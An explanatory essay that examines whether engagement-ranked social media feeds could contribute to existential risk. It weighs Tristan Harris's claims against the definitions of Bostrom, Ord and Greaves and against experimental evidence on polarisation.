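# Can recommender-system harms contribute to existential risk? Where ordinary social harm ends and existential concern begins

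## What do recommender systems optimise, and why has anyone called them an existential risk?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a person from a very large number and puts them in order. Recommender systems choose the posts in a Facebook or Instagram feed, the next video on TikTok, the videos on the YouTube homepage and the rows of films on Netflix. Amazon built the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products to shoppers, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made recommendation central to their products only in the 2010s. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) cites about a billion hours of use a day for Facebook in 2017 and more than a billion for YouTube in 2019, though recommenders did not choose everything people saw in those hours.

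Most social media feeds rank posts by expected engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Critics have long blamed this for distraction, anger and the spread of falsehoods. Some go much further and call the result an existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined to cover threats of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. That claim is easy to misread without knowing how feeds work and what the people making it meant.

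### How a feed is made

Companies' recommender systems differ in detail but share a basic outline, much of which is public. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by a computer scientist for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reconstructs it from research papers, company statements and the internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked.

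A large platform holds far more posts than it could score in the time a page takes to load, so a fast first step narrows them to a few hundred candidates. This step need not be very accurate, since it only selects posts and does not order them. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it or keep watching. Most large platforms base these estimates on roughly the same information, which is how similar users engaged with similar posts. They rely mostly on past behaviour. Age, language and location help when someone has just joined, but matter less as the record of their behaviour grows, which happens quickly. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, generates data on more than half a million videos.

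The system must then turn several probabilities into one number. In the version that Facebook introduced in 2018 under the name "meaningful social interactions", the core of the calculation was a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

and so on for each type of interaction, with an adjustment for how close the user is to the poster. A model learns the probabilities from data, but engineers set the weights by hand. An example with invented numbers makes clear how much hangs on those weights. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a comment for 15, and compare two posts that a user might see.

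| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts for 15 | Score if a comment counts for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0.65 | 0.09 |

Post B wins easily with the heavy weight on comments, but post A comes out slightly ahead with equal weights. Only the weights differ between the two columns; the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips once a comment counts for more than about 1.7 likes, so the argumentative post can beat the pleasant one with a comment weight far below 15.

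Facebook's real weights were at least as lopsided. A reshare at first counted 30 times as much as a like, so a 1% chance of a reshare added as much to a post's score as a 30% chance of a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second change backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he says nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

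After scoring the posts, the system sorts them and makes some corrections. It spreads out posts from the same source, pushes down those a classifier has flagged as likely hate speech, and adds unfamiliar topics to test the user's interest. The user's response becomes data for the next round of predictions. People who post also adapt. A former social media producer at Fox News described deliberately posting divisive content because it drew comments. Narayanan therefore attributes the effects to the algorithm and its users together, and resists the views that the algorithm makes people nasty or merely reflects them. He says researchers are not close to being able to separate the two influences.

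His March 2023 essay gives weights only up to the first half of 2020, so it is a better guide to the mechanism than to any platform's current settings.

### Why engagement is only a proxy

Companies that run recommender systems want advertising revenue, users who come back, and perhaps some civic good. They can't use these goals directly to choose which of two posts to show someone, because nobody can measure how that one choice affects revenue or loyalty a year later. But they can immediately record what the user does with each post, so they use engagement, such as clicks, as a proxy for their goals. That proxy can differ from what users value.

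Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, became ubiquitous. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time, which a misleading thumbnail does little to raise. But people can watch a video to the end and still feel they wasted their time.

Companies also prefer signals they can collect in bulk, which tend to be the ones users give with the least thought. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched, rather than on thumbs up or survey answers, because viewing records were orders of magnitude more plentiful. On TikTok, even a swipe counts as a signal. Narayanan objects that such signals capture quick, automatic reactions. He imagines a user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because she does not look like a stereotypical doctor, then lingers over an angry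 video that he later regrets watching. Tristan Harris, the former Google design ethicist who did more than anyone to spread the existential claim, makes a similar point in a long interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media companies* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He observes that everyone on the freeway turns to stare at a crash, so by the platforms' reasoning the whole world wants car crashes.

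Harder evidence of the gap comes from Facebook. In early 2021 the company surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models on the answers. Posts that reached more people were more likely to fall in the bad group. The first model suppressed objectionable content, but people then opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker model instead. The labels were only users' opinions, so this is hardly proof that popular posts do damage, but Facebook did find that improving a measure of something its users cared about reduced engagement.

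Platforms usually judge a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This works for individual reactions over days or weeks, and it can work over longer periods. Facebook, for example, learned from a year-long test that extra notifications raised engagement at first and then lowered it. But Narayanan argues that this method can't detect harm to a whole society, even in principle, because a decaying democracy affects the comparison group too. Such harms would matter most to the existential claim, and clean test results don't rule them out, but the claim's defenders can't use these tests as evidence for them either.

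These criticisms apply to ranking by a particular measure, not to ranking itself. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it ranked its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in it. A newest-first feed also favours some posters over others.

### How the claim arose

The early complaint about this gap between metrics and values was fairly modest. In a post for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where time and money do the most good, Vendrov and Nixon argued that the most popular systems optimise for numbers "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They thought it would be valuable to align the systems with what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. They also gave a rough estimate of the harm to users' wellbeing and argued that the work would help with the safety of advanced AI. They mentioned existential risk chiefly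 as something that better recommenders might help to reduce, by making societies steadier and wiser, and did not base their case on the feeds themselves posing such a risk. In October 2021 they added a note to the post conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative".

The word "existential" reached a wide public through *The Social Dilemma*, a film that mixes interviews with acted scenes. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020 and came to Netflix on 9 September. According to Harris, 38 million households saw it in the first 28 days. By then he was running the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against manipulative product design.

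Several people in the film predict catastrophe, but of different kinds. Scientific American's *Big Tech, Out-of-Control Capitalism and the End of Civilization* (2020), a review of the film, reports that Tim Kendall, who once ran monetisation at Facebook, feared civil war in the near term. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, looking twenty years ahead, predicted a failure to deal with climate change, democracies sliding into autocratic dysfunction and a ruined world economy, and concluded that "we probably don't survive". VentureBeat's *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a preview of the film, quotes him adding that he sees the matter as existential. These are insiders' hunches, and Lanier does not explain in either report how a feed would cause each of the disasters he names.

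Soon afterwards, Grimes (2020) posted *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He compared Harris's claim with Bostrom's definition and suggested that it might fit the part about permanent damage to humanity's potential, even if it did not fit the part about extinction. The comparison was useful because it gave the claim a test it could fail, whereas "existential threat" in a documentary might mean only that something is very bad.

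### What Harris meant

In the film, as VentureBeat quotes him, Harris points to "the technology's ability to bring out the worst in society" and calls that "worst in society" the existential threat. He denies that the technology itself is the threat.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, published in December 2020, Harris lists a dozen or so connected effects, including shorter attention spans, isolation, addiction, polarisation and loss of trust, which he collectively calls "human downgrading". When the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asks whether the chief problem is that people now have different perceptions of reality, Harris ranks this among the strongest harms. In his view, each user gets a private world that confirms what they already believe. He calls the result "3 billion Truman Shows", after the film about a man who lives unknowingly on a television set. Societies need to agree on what is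 true before they can agree on what to do, and for some problems the time left to agree is shrinking. Harris gives AI safety, nuclear technology and climate change as examples.

The claim has two steps. Feeds optimised for engagement erode a society's ability to reach agreement, and a society in that state fails to deal with some other threat that could end or cripple it. The existential risk comes from the second step, which is not about recommender systems. Testing the claim therefore means asking both how much feeds in particular weaken agreement and how much agreement would have done to avert the disaster. Harris tends to conflate the two steps. At one point he says that the present stalemate already amounts to living in "kind of an existential world", without addressing whether the stalemate is permanent or causes anything irreparable.

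He also tells Wiblin that social media might be the largest tool for mass coordination people have ever had, and perhaps the one they need against climate change or the risks of AI. This is consistent with the two-link reading, since it would be odd to propose the software as part of the solution if the danger lay in the software itself.

Harris seems to overstate the control that recommender systems have over individual users. He says that the companies hold a "voodoo doll" of each user, a model that predicts the person's next action with growing precision. Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. A low rate does not prove that the predictions are bad, since a system that gives posts a 1% chance of engagement is accurate if users engage with one in a hundred. But it is hard to reconcile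 with the idea that platforms control each user. Narayanan argues that these systems are powerful in aggregate, because they can find what will spread through a large population and match niche material with the few people receptive to it. That power is still relevant to Harris's argument, which is more about whole societies than individual users.

Harris has since turned to AI. By February 2024, How I Built This, in *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris*, presented him as a campaigner warning that AI could pose an existential threat, and in March 2026 the host of The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* introduced him as having shifted away from social media. This shift does not mean he has retracted his earlier case, and he treats the two subjects as connected. In an interview with Goldman Sachs, he contrasted the moment when AI takes people's jobs with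 a "much earlier point" at which technology gets the better of human weaknesses, and traced the harms in the film to that earlier point. Still, the fullest statement of the case against feeds is now several years old.

### The sceptics' first reply

The first person to object on the forum had not seen the film and relied on a summary of it. The commenter agreed that many of the effects were terrible and said they were part of the reason for staying off social media. But they did not seem to amount to threats of existential catastrophe, and the commenter asked whether there were any concrete mechanisms.

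Someone making this reply could accept every item on Harris's list and still deny that recommender systems are an existential risk, because humanity as a whole could recover from depression, bad elections and even a civil war. A defender must then explain what would make the damage permanent. One defender on the forum answered that disinformation spreads six times faster than the truth and so undermines democracy and consensus. Others doubted the premise and linked to research that finds the reach of fake news and the power of echo chambers smaller than people suppose. Even if the premise holds, the answer describes a grave political problem without explaining why the damage would be permanent.

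Wiblin also argued that social media should be compared with what people would otherwise read and watch, since it will always look bad next to calm reflection and Wikipedia. People read sensational tabloids and befriended those who shared their politics long before feeds existed, and television also made its money by holding attention. He added that conspiracy theories spread on WhatsApp, which does not rank messages, and that Australia had the same platforms as the United States without, in his impression, the same rise in political hatred. Harris replied that ranking acts as an amplifier, so a country that starts out divided needs fewer rounds of the feedback loop to reach open hostility. That is a reasonable explanation of the difference between countries, but it also implies that the feed can only amplify something already there, which makes it harder to determine how much of the blame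 belongs to the feed.

Harris said that many of the older warnings about television and other new media were accurate, but "just may not have played out in the totally catastrophic way" that people imagined. A sceptic could say the same of warnings about recommender systems. Harris thinks the difference this time is mainly scale, with one set of design choices influencing some 3 billion people daily through systems that change faster than anyone outside the companies can study them.

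### Routes from harm to catastrophe

If harm alone is not enough to make recommender systems an existential risk, calling them one requires a path from the feed to something irreversible. The people who argued about this in 2020 proposed several such paths, some in a sentence and some at length.

The argument closest to Harris's own words is that the feed is an existential risk factor, a condition that is not itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. A commenter on Grimes's question took this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and argued that if everyone is following political scandals while a pandemic far worse than COVID-19 spreads, the chance of containing it falls. Recommender systems direct the attention of billions of people, including those best placed to help.

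The same commenter argued, more boldly, that the danger might lie in the software after all. People who fear artificial general intelligence, a system that could match humans across the whole range of intellectual work, often reason that a powerful optimiser with a trivial goal could do enormous damage. The commenter considered recommender systems the most sophisticated optimisers then in use. Another participant objected that a general intelligence could, by definition, do everything a recommender can and presumably more, so the case for fearing general intelligence is at least as strong as the case for fearing recommenders.

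The sceptic who had asked for mechanisms suggested a third possibility, that the surveillance feeds make possible might help to establish an irreversible dystopia. In this case a government or a company would do the lasting damage, using data and influence that the feed supplies.

Feeds might also change what people want. A forum commenter imagined algorithms gradually shifting human preferences, with everyone's apparent consent, until people were content with shallow lives that the commenter's own generation would have thought a poor use of human potential. The scenario is troubling partly because no one in it would have cause to complain. The commenter was reasonably unsure whether it counts as an existential risk, since that depends on whose standards we use to judge that a future has been lost.

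Lanier's forecast suggests a path to existential catastrophe without a single decisive event. Climate policy fails, democracies weaken and economies falter. Civilisation could survive any one of these alone, but together they leave it unable to repair itself. This route is the closest to harms that people already attribute to social media, but it is also the one where the contribution of recommender systems would be hardest to separate from other causes.

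## What does Bostrom's definition require?

Grimes could test Harris's claim because Bostrom had defined existential risk fairly precisely. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described it as a risk that could wipe out all intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reworded this as a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic ...".

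The newer version adds the words "premature" and "desirable". Humanity will inevitably die out, and Bostrom does not count this as a catastrophe if it happens after people have realised a reasonably large part of their potential. Because of the word "desirable", anyone applying the definition has to judge which futures are worth having. Both versions refer to intelligent life that began on Earth rather than to human beings, because he sees no reason why the boundaries of a biological species should match what is valuable. It might be a very good outcome if our descendants changed a great deal.

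### Scope, severity and probability

Bostrom measures the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), its severity (how badly) and its probability. In 2002 he used three levels of scope and two of severity, and defined an existential risk as one that was both global and "terminal". Terminal harms included more than death; for a single person, he gave permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as examples. His 2013 grid divides scope and severity more finely and includes examples.

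| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (all or almost all future generations) | One original Picasso destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | **Existential risk** |
| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | Loss of one species of beetle | A dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
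| Local | Congestion from one extra car | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An endurable harm does significant damage without completely ruining quality of life. An existential risk must be at least crushing and at least pan-generational. This excludes a worldwide tyranny that soon ends, and it excludes the destruction of cultural heritage, even though that is irreversible.

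The civil war that Tim Kendall feared would devastate its victims, but it would be local. A worldwide loss of trust lasting several generations would probably count as endurable, like a temporary dark age. Bostrom classed severe global recessions, a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them. Much of Jaron Lanier's forecast therefore also falls short of existential risk, unless something prevents the recovery.

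Some critics think this bar is far too high. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that the 2002 typology demotes violence and mass suffering on a planetary scale. The critics are right that Bostrom ranks such harms lower. He says that an endurable risk may be very serious and quite unacceptable, but he also describes even the worst catastrophes of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Their objection is a reason to care about harms that humanity would survive, including any that feeds cause, but it gives no reason to think those harms are existential in Bostrom's sense.

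The scope column also mixes how far a harm spreads with how long it lasts, a flaw Torres (2015) identifies in an earlier version of the grid in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*. The bombing of Hiroshima was local, yet several generations lived with its effects. A feed that damaged one country's institutions for two centuries would be just as hard to place. Torres would assess spread and duration separately. This is useful for feeds because the same few platforms operate almost everywhere, and a harm's spread to many countries is little evidence that it will last.

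Bostrom sets no minimum probability. He uses "probability" to mean the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the available evidence, so something can be risky now and turn out to have been harmless all along. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Before the first atomic bomb went off, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because people did not yet know that.

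A sceptic therefore can't dismiss the claim about feeds just by saying that they probably won't wreck civilisation. Bostrom adds that when an analysis gives a tiny chance of disaster, the chance of a crucial flaw in the analysis may be much larger. He thinks this matters especially for new technology and complex social dynamics, and feeds involve both. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

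(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven times the original estimate. Nearly all of that comes from the one in a thousand, though, and a defender of the claim has to give some reason for choosing that figure. Otherwise the same sum would turn anything poorly understood into an existential risk. Calling feeds an existential risk in this weak sense commits nobody to very much until they say how probable the disaster is and how it would happen.

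### Four classes of existential risk

Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes by what happens before and after "technological maturity", which he defines as having capabilities that bring humanity's economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

Human extinction, the most familiar class of existential risk, means humanity dying out before it reaches technological maturity. To cause this, a feed would have to lead to the death of everyone, including people who have never used one. Ranking videos can't do this directly, so the feed would have to act through something lethal, such as a war or a pandemic.

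In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, collapse repeatedly or stop at a plateau. Feeds seem unlikely to cause a permanent collapse, because they need phones, data centres and a working electricity grid. A deep enough collapse would switch them off, and the survivors could rebuild without them. Something else would have to prevent the recovery, and Bostrom suggests that earlier generations might have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract. He also argues that the longer the period considered, the more likely civilisation is to break out of a plateau or a cycle of collapses, either by reaching maturity or by falling into ruin.

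Still, a plateau is the kind of stagnation that feeds could most plausibly help cause. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that took over the world and used surveillance or mind control to protect its government from revolt. He added that other stable social arrangements might also halt progress permanently. Feeds might help keep such an arrangement in place by controlling what people see. But they would have to do so everywhere and against every new generation of dissidents, and ranking by engagement is not itself hard to reverse. YouTube, for example, dropped its ranking by clicks in 2012. Bostrom's example of a regime that nobody could overthrow has ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain, which are much stronger tools than feeds.

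Flawed realisation covers futures in which humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". People achieve only a small part of the value they could have, and nobody can feasibly correct this. Bostrom's examples include a wealthy civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, and a future with vast numbers of very happy minds but without some other crucial ingredient. The second is close to what one forum commenter feared in 2020, that algorithms would gradually train people to be content with shallow lives. To count as flawed realisation, that change in values would have to last into an age of far greater knowledge and power, with nobody then both willing and able to reverse it.

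A mature civilisation might also start well but be bound to decay, for instance because it had split into competing factions that nothing could reunite. Bostrom is describing divisions that exist when humanity reaches maturity, so today's political polarisation would count only if it lasted until then.

The remaining class is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom includes it mainly for completeness, since he thinks we can do nothing about it now beyond reaching maturity in good shape. Any damage that present-day feeds did to humanity's condition at maturity would belong under flawed realisation.

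Whether humanity has gone extinct or stagnated is a question of fact, but whether a mature civilisation is dismally flawed depends partly on values. Torres argues that the same is true of "potential". Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to move beyond their present nature, may measure potential by growth and technical power. An anarcho-primitivist may think that life would reach its full potential if humanity returned to hunting and gathering, and could even welcome a feed that halted industrial society. Bostrom accepts that the concept depends partly on values but thinks some cases are clear. Almost everyone would agree that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology lying unused, had failed to achieve its potential.

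Bostrom also denies that agreement on a future would show it to be good. If a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it liked, and everyone agreed on one, they might still choose a future that was dismally flawed. This supports the forum commenter's point that something could have gone wrong even if people were satisfied with shallow lives, but it doesn't show that those lives would be a catastrophe.

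None of these outcomes has to be sudden. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of whether a catastrophe must be a specific event, or even look catastrophic. The 2002 paper used an earlier classification of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, in which a whimper was a gradual but irrevocable loss of the things we value. Bostrom placed whimpers in a posthuman civilisation, but he thought much earlier choices might determine whether humanity started down such a path.

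### How long is permanent?

The sceptics on the forum believed that humanity could recover from almost everything on Harris's list. That is a powerful objection under Bostrom's definition, which allows a very long time for recovery. Bostrom cares mainly about whether humanity gets onto a track that will eventually put most of the resources it can reach to good use. He thinks a brief delay matters less, and he counts "even several million years" as brief.

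This is less strange when set beside the size of the future he has in mind. In his most conservative estimate, Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that comes to

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives,

or ten million billion. A delay of five million years would take up half of one per cent of that period, and a century of ruined politics would take up one ten-millionth. On this scale, a harm could outlast everyone now alive and all of their grandchildren and still be very brief.

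Torres objects that the word "permanent" is too strong. Bostrom's definition would exclude something that crippled civilisation for millions or even billions of years if people then recovered, which seems hard to accept. But even if ten thousand years counted as permanent, a defender of the claim about feeds would still need to explain why the damage would last so many times longer than feeds have existed.

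A different view of whose future matters would change the timescale much more. Many people alive today would like a chance to become posthuman, and will miss it if the necessary technology arrives after they die. Bostrom notes that if "desirable" refers especially to people now living, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would involve a major existential risk. He leaves open whether we should define it that way. By that standard, feeds might pose an existential risk if they slowed progress by a lifetime, as might a badly run system of research grants. In 2013 Bostrom mainly assumed, for simplicity, that a life of a given quality and length has the same value whenever someone lives it. Under that assumption, a delay of a few generations matters very little.

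### Keeping options alive

The passage most helpful to Harris comes later in the 2013 paper. Bostrom suspects that our present ideas about value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. So he thinks we should keep our options open and get better at choosing between them. Ideally, humanity would reach a state with much greater intelligence and knowledge, sounder judgement, greater technology and resources, and a better ability to solve problems that need global coordination, without corrupting its values. Coordination and resources would give people more options, judgement would help them foresee where each option leads, and uncorrupted values would make them more likely to want a good one.

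Harris's complaints match much of this list. He says feeds shorten attention and give people private versions of reality, which is bad for judgement. Polarisation and loss of trust make coordination harder, and if feeds also change what people want, they may be corrupting values. A reader of the passage could reasonably conclude that feeds are damaging several things humanity's future depends on.

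Bostrom is describing how to avoid an existential catastrophe in this passage, and he does not say that a setback in judgement or coordination is itself one. A society with bad judgement may be more likely to lose its future, but it has not yet lost it and may recover its judgement first. For most of history, people had much less knowledge and global coordination, and this did not destroy humanity's potential.

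His next argument helps the defender more. He suggests that some technologies might be fatal to any civilisation that acquired them before it had enough insight and coordination. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is an easy way of causing enormous harm that nobody can defend against. He also compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which will crash if it only hovers until its fuel runs out. In that situation a temporary lapse could have permanent results. Ten years of bad judgement would hardly matter in a future of a billion years, unless someone drew a black ball in that decade. The invention would then cause the permanent damage, and feeds would have contributed by leaving people less able to deal with it.

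More coordination is not always safer. Bostrom warns in a note that coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population could lead to permanent totalitarian rule.

### Ord's shorter definition and risk factors

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe much more briefly than Bostrom does, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. The definition doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces a passage in which Ord explains that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or the successors of Homo sapiens. Recommender feeds don't meet this definition any more easily than they meet Bostrom's.

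Ord's idea of an existential risk factor is easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, since a risk factor only has to make an existential catastrophe more likely. His example is war between great powers, which could make extinction more likely without itself killing everyone. A forum commenter applied the idea to feeds in 2020. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk factor*, which cites Ord's book, pairs risk factors with existential security factors, which make an existential catastrophe less likely.

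A global but endurable harm, in the middle of Bostrom's grid, counts as a risk factor if it raises the chance of something in the top right corner. It doesn't have to be crushing, pan-generational or permanent itself. This fits Harris's two-step argument and also allows for his hope that social media might help people to coordinate, since software that is a risk factor now could become a security factor if it were managed differently.

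Saying that something contributes to existential risk means very little without an estimate of how much it raises the risk, and such estimates are hard to find. Tabloid newspapers and bad schools might also raise the chance of catastrophe slightly. Showing that recommender feeds do the same would not show that they deserve the kind of attention people give to nuclear weapons.

### Is a cause of catastrophe also a catastrophe?

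Bostrom and Ord both rely on the word "potential", which is ambiguous. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines what it might mean. One possibility is the value of the best future that is still possible. She considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and will very probably rule until humanity dies out, with a 1% chance of being overthrown. A wonderful future remains possible, so humanity's potential in this sense has not fallen. That seems absurd, because people who study existential risk worry about exactly this sort of takeover.

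Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. To illustrate her case with invented numbers, suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime 5 and immediate extinction 0. After the takeover, the best possible future is still worth 100, but the expected value is only (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 5), or about 6.

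She also considers a definition based on value actually lost. If rebels do overthrow the regime, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe on that definition, because most of the future's value survived. On the definition based on expected value, it was a catastrophe, and humanity was then very lucky. Both definitions are reasonable, but nobody could be sure until much later whether feeds were catastrophic in terms of value actually lost. People could in principle judge the loss in expected value now, though they would need probabilities for futures with and without feeds.

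Greaves then makes the size of the loss precise. An event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − expected value given immediate extinction),

where α is some large fraction. She says it might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable, and thinks a vague threshold suits a vague concept. The choice between these two figures is unlikely to matter for feeds. Suppose that the future will be either good or no better than extinction, and that the chance of a good one is 80%. An event would have to cut that chance to below 8% to meet the stricter threshold and to below 40% to meet the looser one. If feeds lowered it from 80% to 76%, they would destroy a twentieth of the future's expected value. On Bostrom's reckoning that would be an enormous loss, and an excellent reason to change the feeds, but it would not be an existential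 catastrophe on either threshold. Feeds would be a very large risk factor.

An event that leads to the loss of most of the future's value may still not count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves gives the example of helping someone across a road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which people are later born, and as a result a permanent dictatorship takes over a century later. If an existential catastrophe is any event that brings about such a loss, then helping that person was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it may be more natural to call it a harmless event that caused one, although she does not regard calling it a catastrophe as a serious mistake. Nobody could have predicted the result, and not helping might just as easily have led to a dictatorship.

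Greaves points out that if we tried to avoid this by counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 tsunami were part of the tsunami, we would exclude the standard examples too. Most of what humanity loses in an extinction or a permanent dictatorship is spread over the whole later future. She prefers to look at whether an event lowers expected value, which excludes freak chains of causes because nobody could have expected them.

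Feeds fall somewhere between helping a stranger and installing a dictator. Harris offers a mechanism that he thinks works in many countries, so any resulting disaster would hardly be a fluke. If he is right, we can blame feeds for raising the risk in a way that we can't blame someone who helps a stranger. But if a lethal pandemic spread because people no longer trusted each other, the pandemic would be the catastrophe and feeds would be one of its causes. For feeds to be an existential catastrophe themselves, their expected damage to the future would have to be comparable with that of extinction, regardless of which later events caused the deaths.

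Causing damage also differs from revealing it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent while most people still hope to overthrow it. If they discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, but the catastrophe would have happened earlier, at the takeover. She therefore asks what an event would change, not just what we should conclude on learning of it. Similarly, a feed full of political hatred is evidence that a society is in trouble, and seeing it might lower our expectations, but the feed is to blame only to the extent that the society would have been better off without it. The dictatorship example also gives sceptics a reason for caution, since a loss could be permanent long before anyone noticed.

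A loss can be enormous without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh the loss from extinction, so a definition based only on expected value would count it as an existential catastrophe. Her preferred definition is therefore the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, which brings her close to Bostrom again. Under this definition, anyone who claims that recommender feeds contribute to existential risk must still explain why people could not recover.

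### The trouble with "existential"

Many people understand an existential risk as a risk to existence. In 2015, Torres thought writers used the term more often for human extinction than in Bostrom's wider sense, and quoted the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. Torres also found "terminal" an odd word for harms that people might live through. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that many of the wider cases are not obviously about the existence of anything, but replies that this would be a reason to choose another word, and that the wider idea would still need a definition. One could also say that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake.

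This confusion is a particular problem for the claim about feeds. Someone who hears in a documentary that social media is an existential threat will probably think of extinction, which feeds could cause only indirectly. The wider sense makes the claim more plausible, but the claim then depends on a judgement about what would make the future good and on evidence that the loss would be permanent.

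## What harm have feeds been shown to cause?

Someone who feels angry after an hour of scrolling might blame the posts, their order, the app as a whole or the lost hour. A recommender system is directly responsible only for selecting and ordering the posts. Harris's argument begins with the claim that feeds optimised for engagement make it harder for people to agree, which is true only if a different ranking would have made it easier for the same people to agree.

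Researchers try to separate these influences by changing one of them for a random group of users. Replacing an engagement-ranked feed with a newest-first one tests the ranking. Moving hostile posts up or down the feed tests the effect of that content, regardless of why it appeared there. Paying people to deactivate their accounts tests the effect of the whole platform. None of these experiments tests the effect of phones. The separation is never perfect. For example, a newest-first feed is usually duller, and people spend less time on it.

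Most of the experiments measure affective polarisation, dislike of people who support the opposing party. Researchers often ask participants for a rating on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They report many effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a change of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

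### What the ranking puts in front of people

There is good evidence that ranking by engagement can select nastier posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the top ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

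The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger rose to 0.75. Both feeds drew on the same person's account, so whom that person follows can't fully explain the gap.

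Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall than those in the newest-first feed (0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (0.18 standard deviations). This is direct evidence of a gap between engagement and what users value. But ranking tweets by users' stated preferences might not close that gap in a way that helps society. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, mainly because fewer tweets came from political opponents or attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

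The study covered a single point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants also had to consider tweets that they might normally have scrolled past. The algorithm influenced even the newest-first feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the ranking on X also changed which sorts of accounts people saw. They compared the first 100 posts in users' algorithmic and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts increased by about 20% and liberal posts by 3%. Entertainment posts also increased, so the algorithm did not promote only political content.

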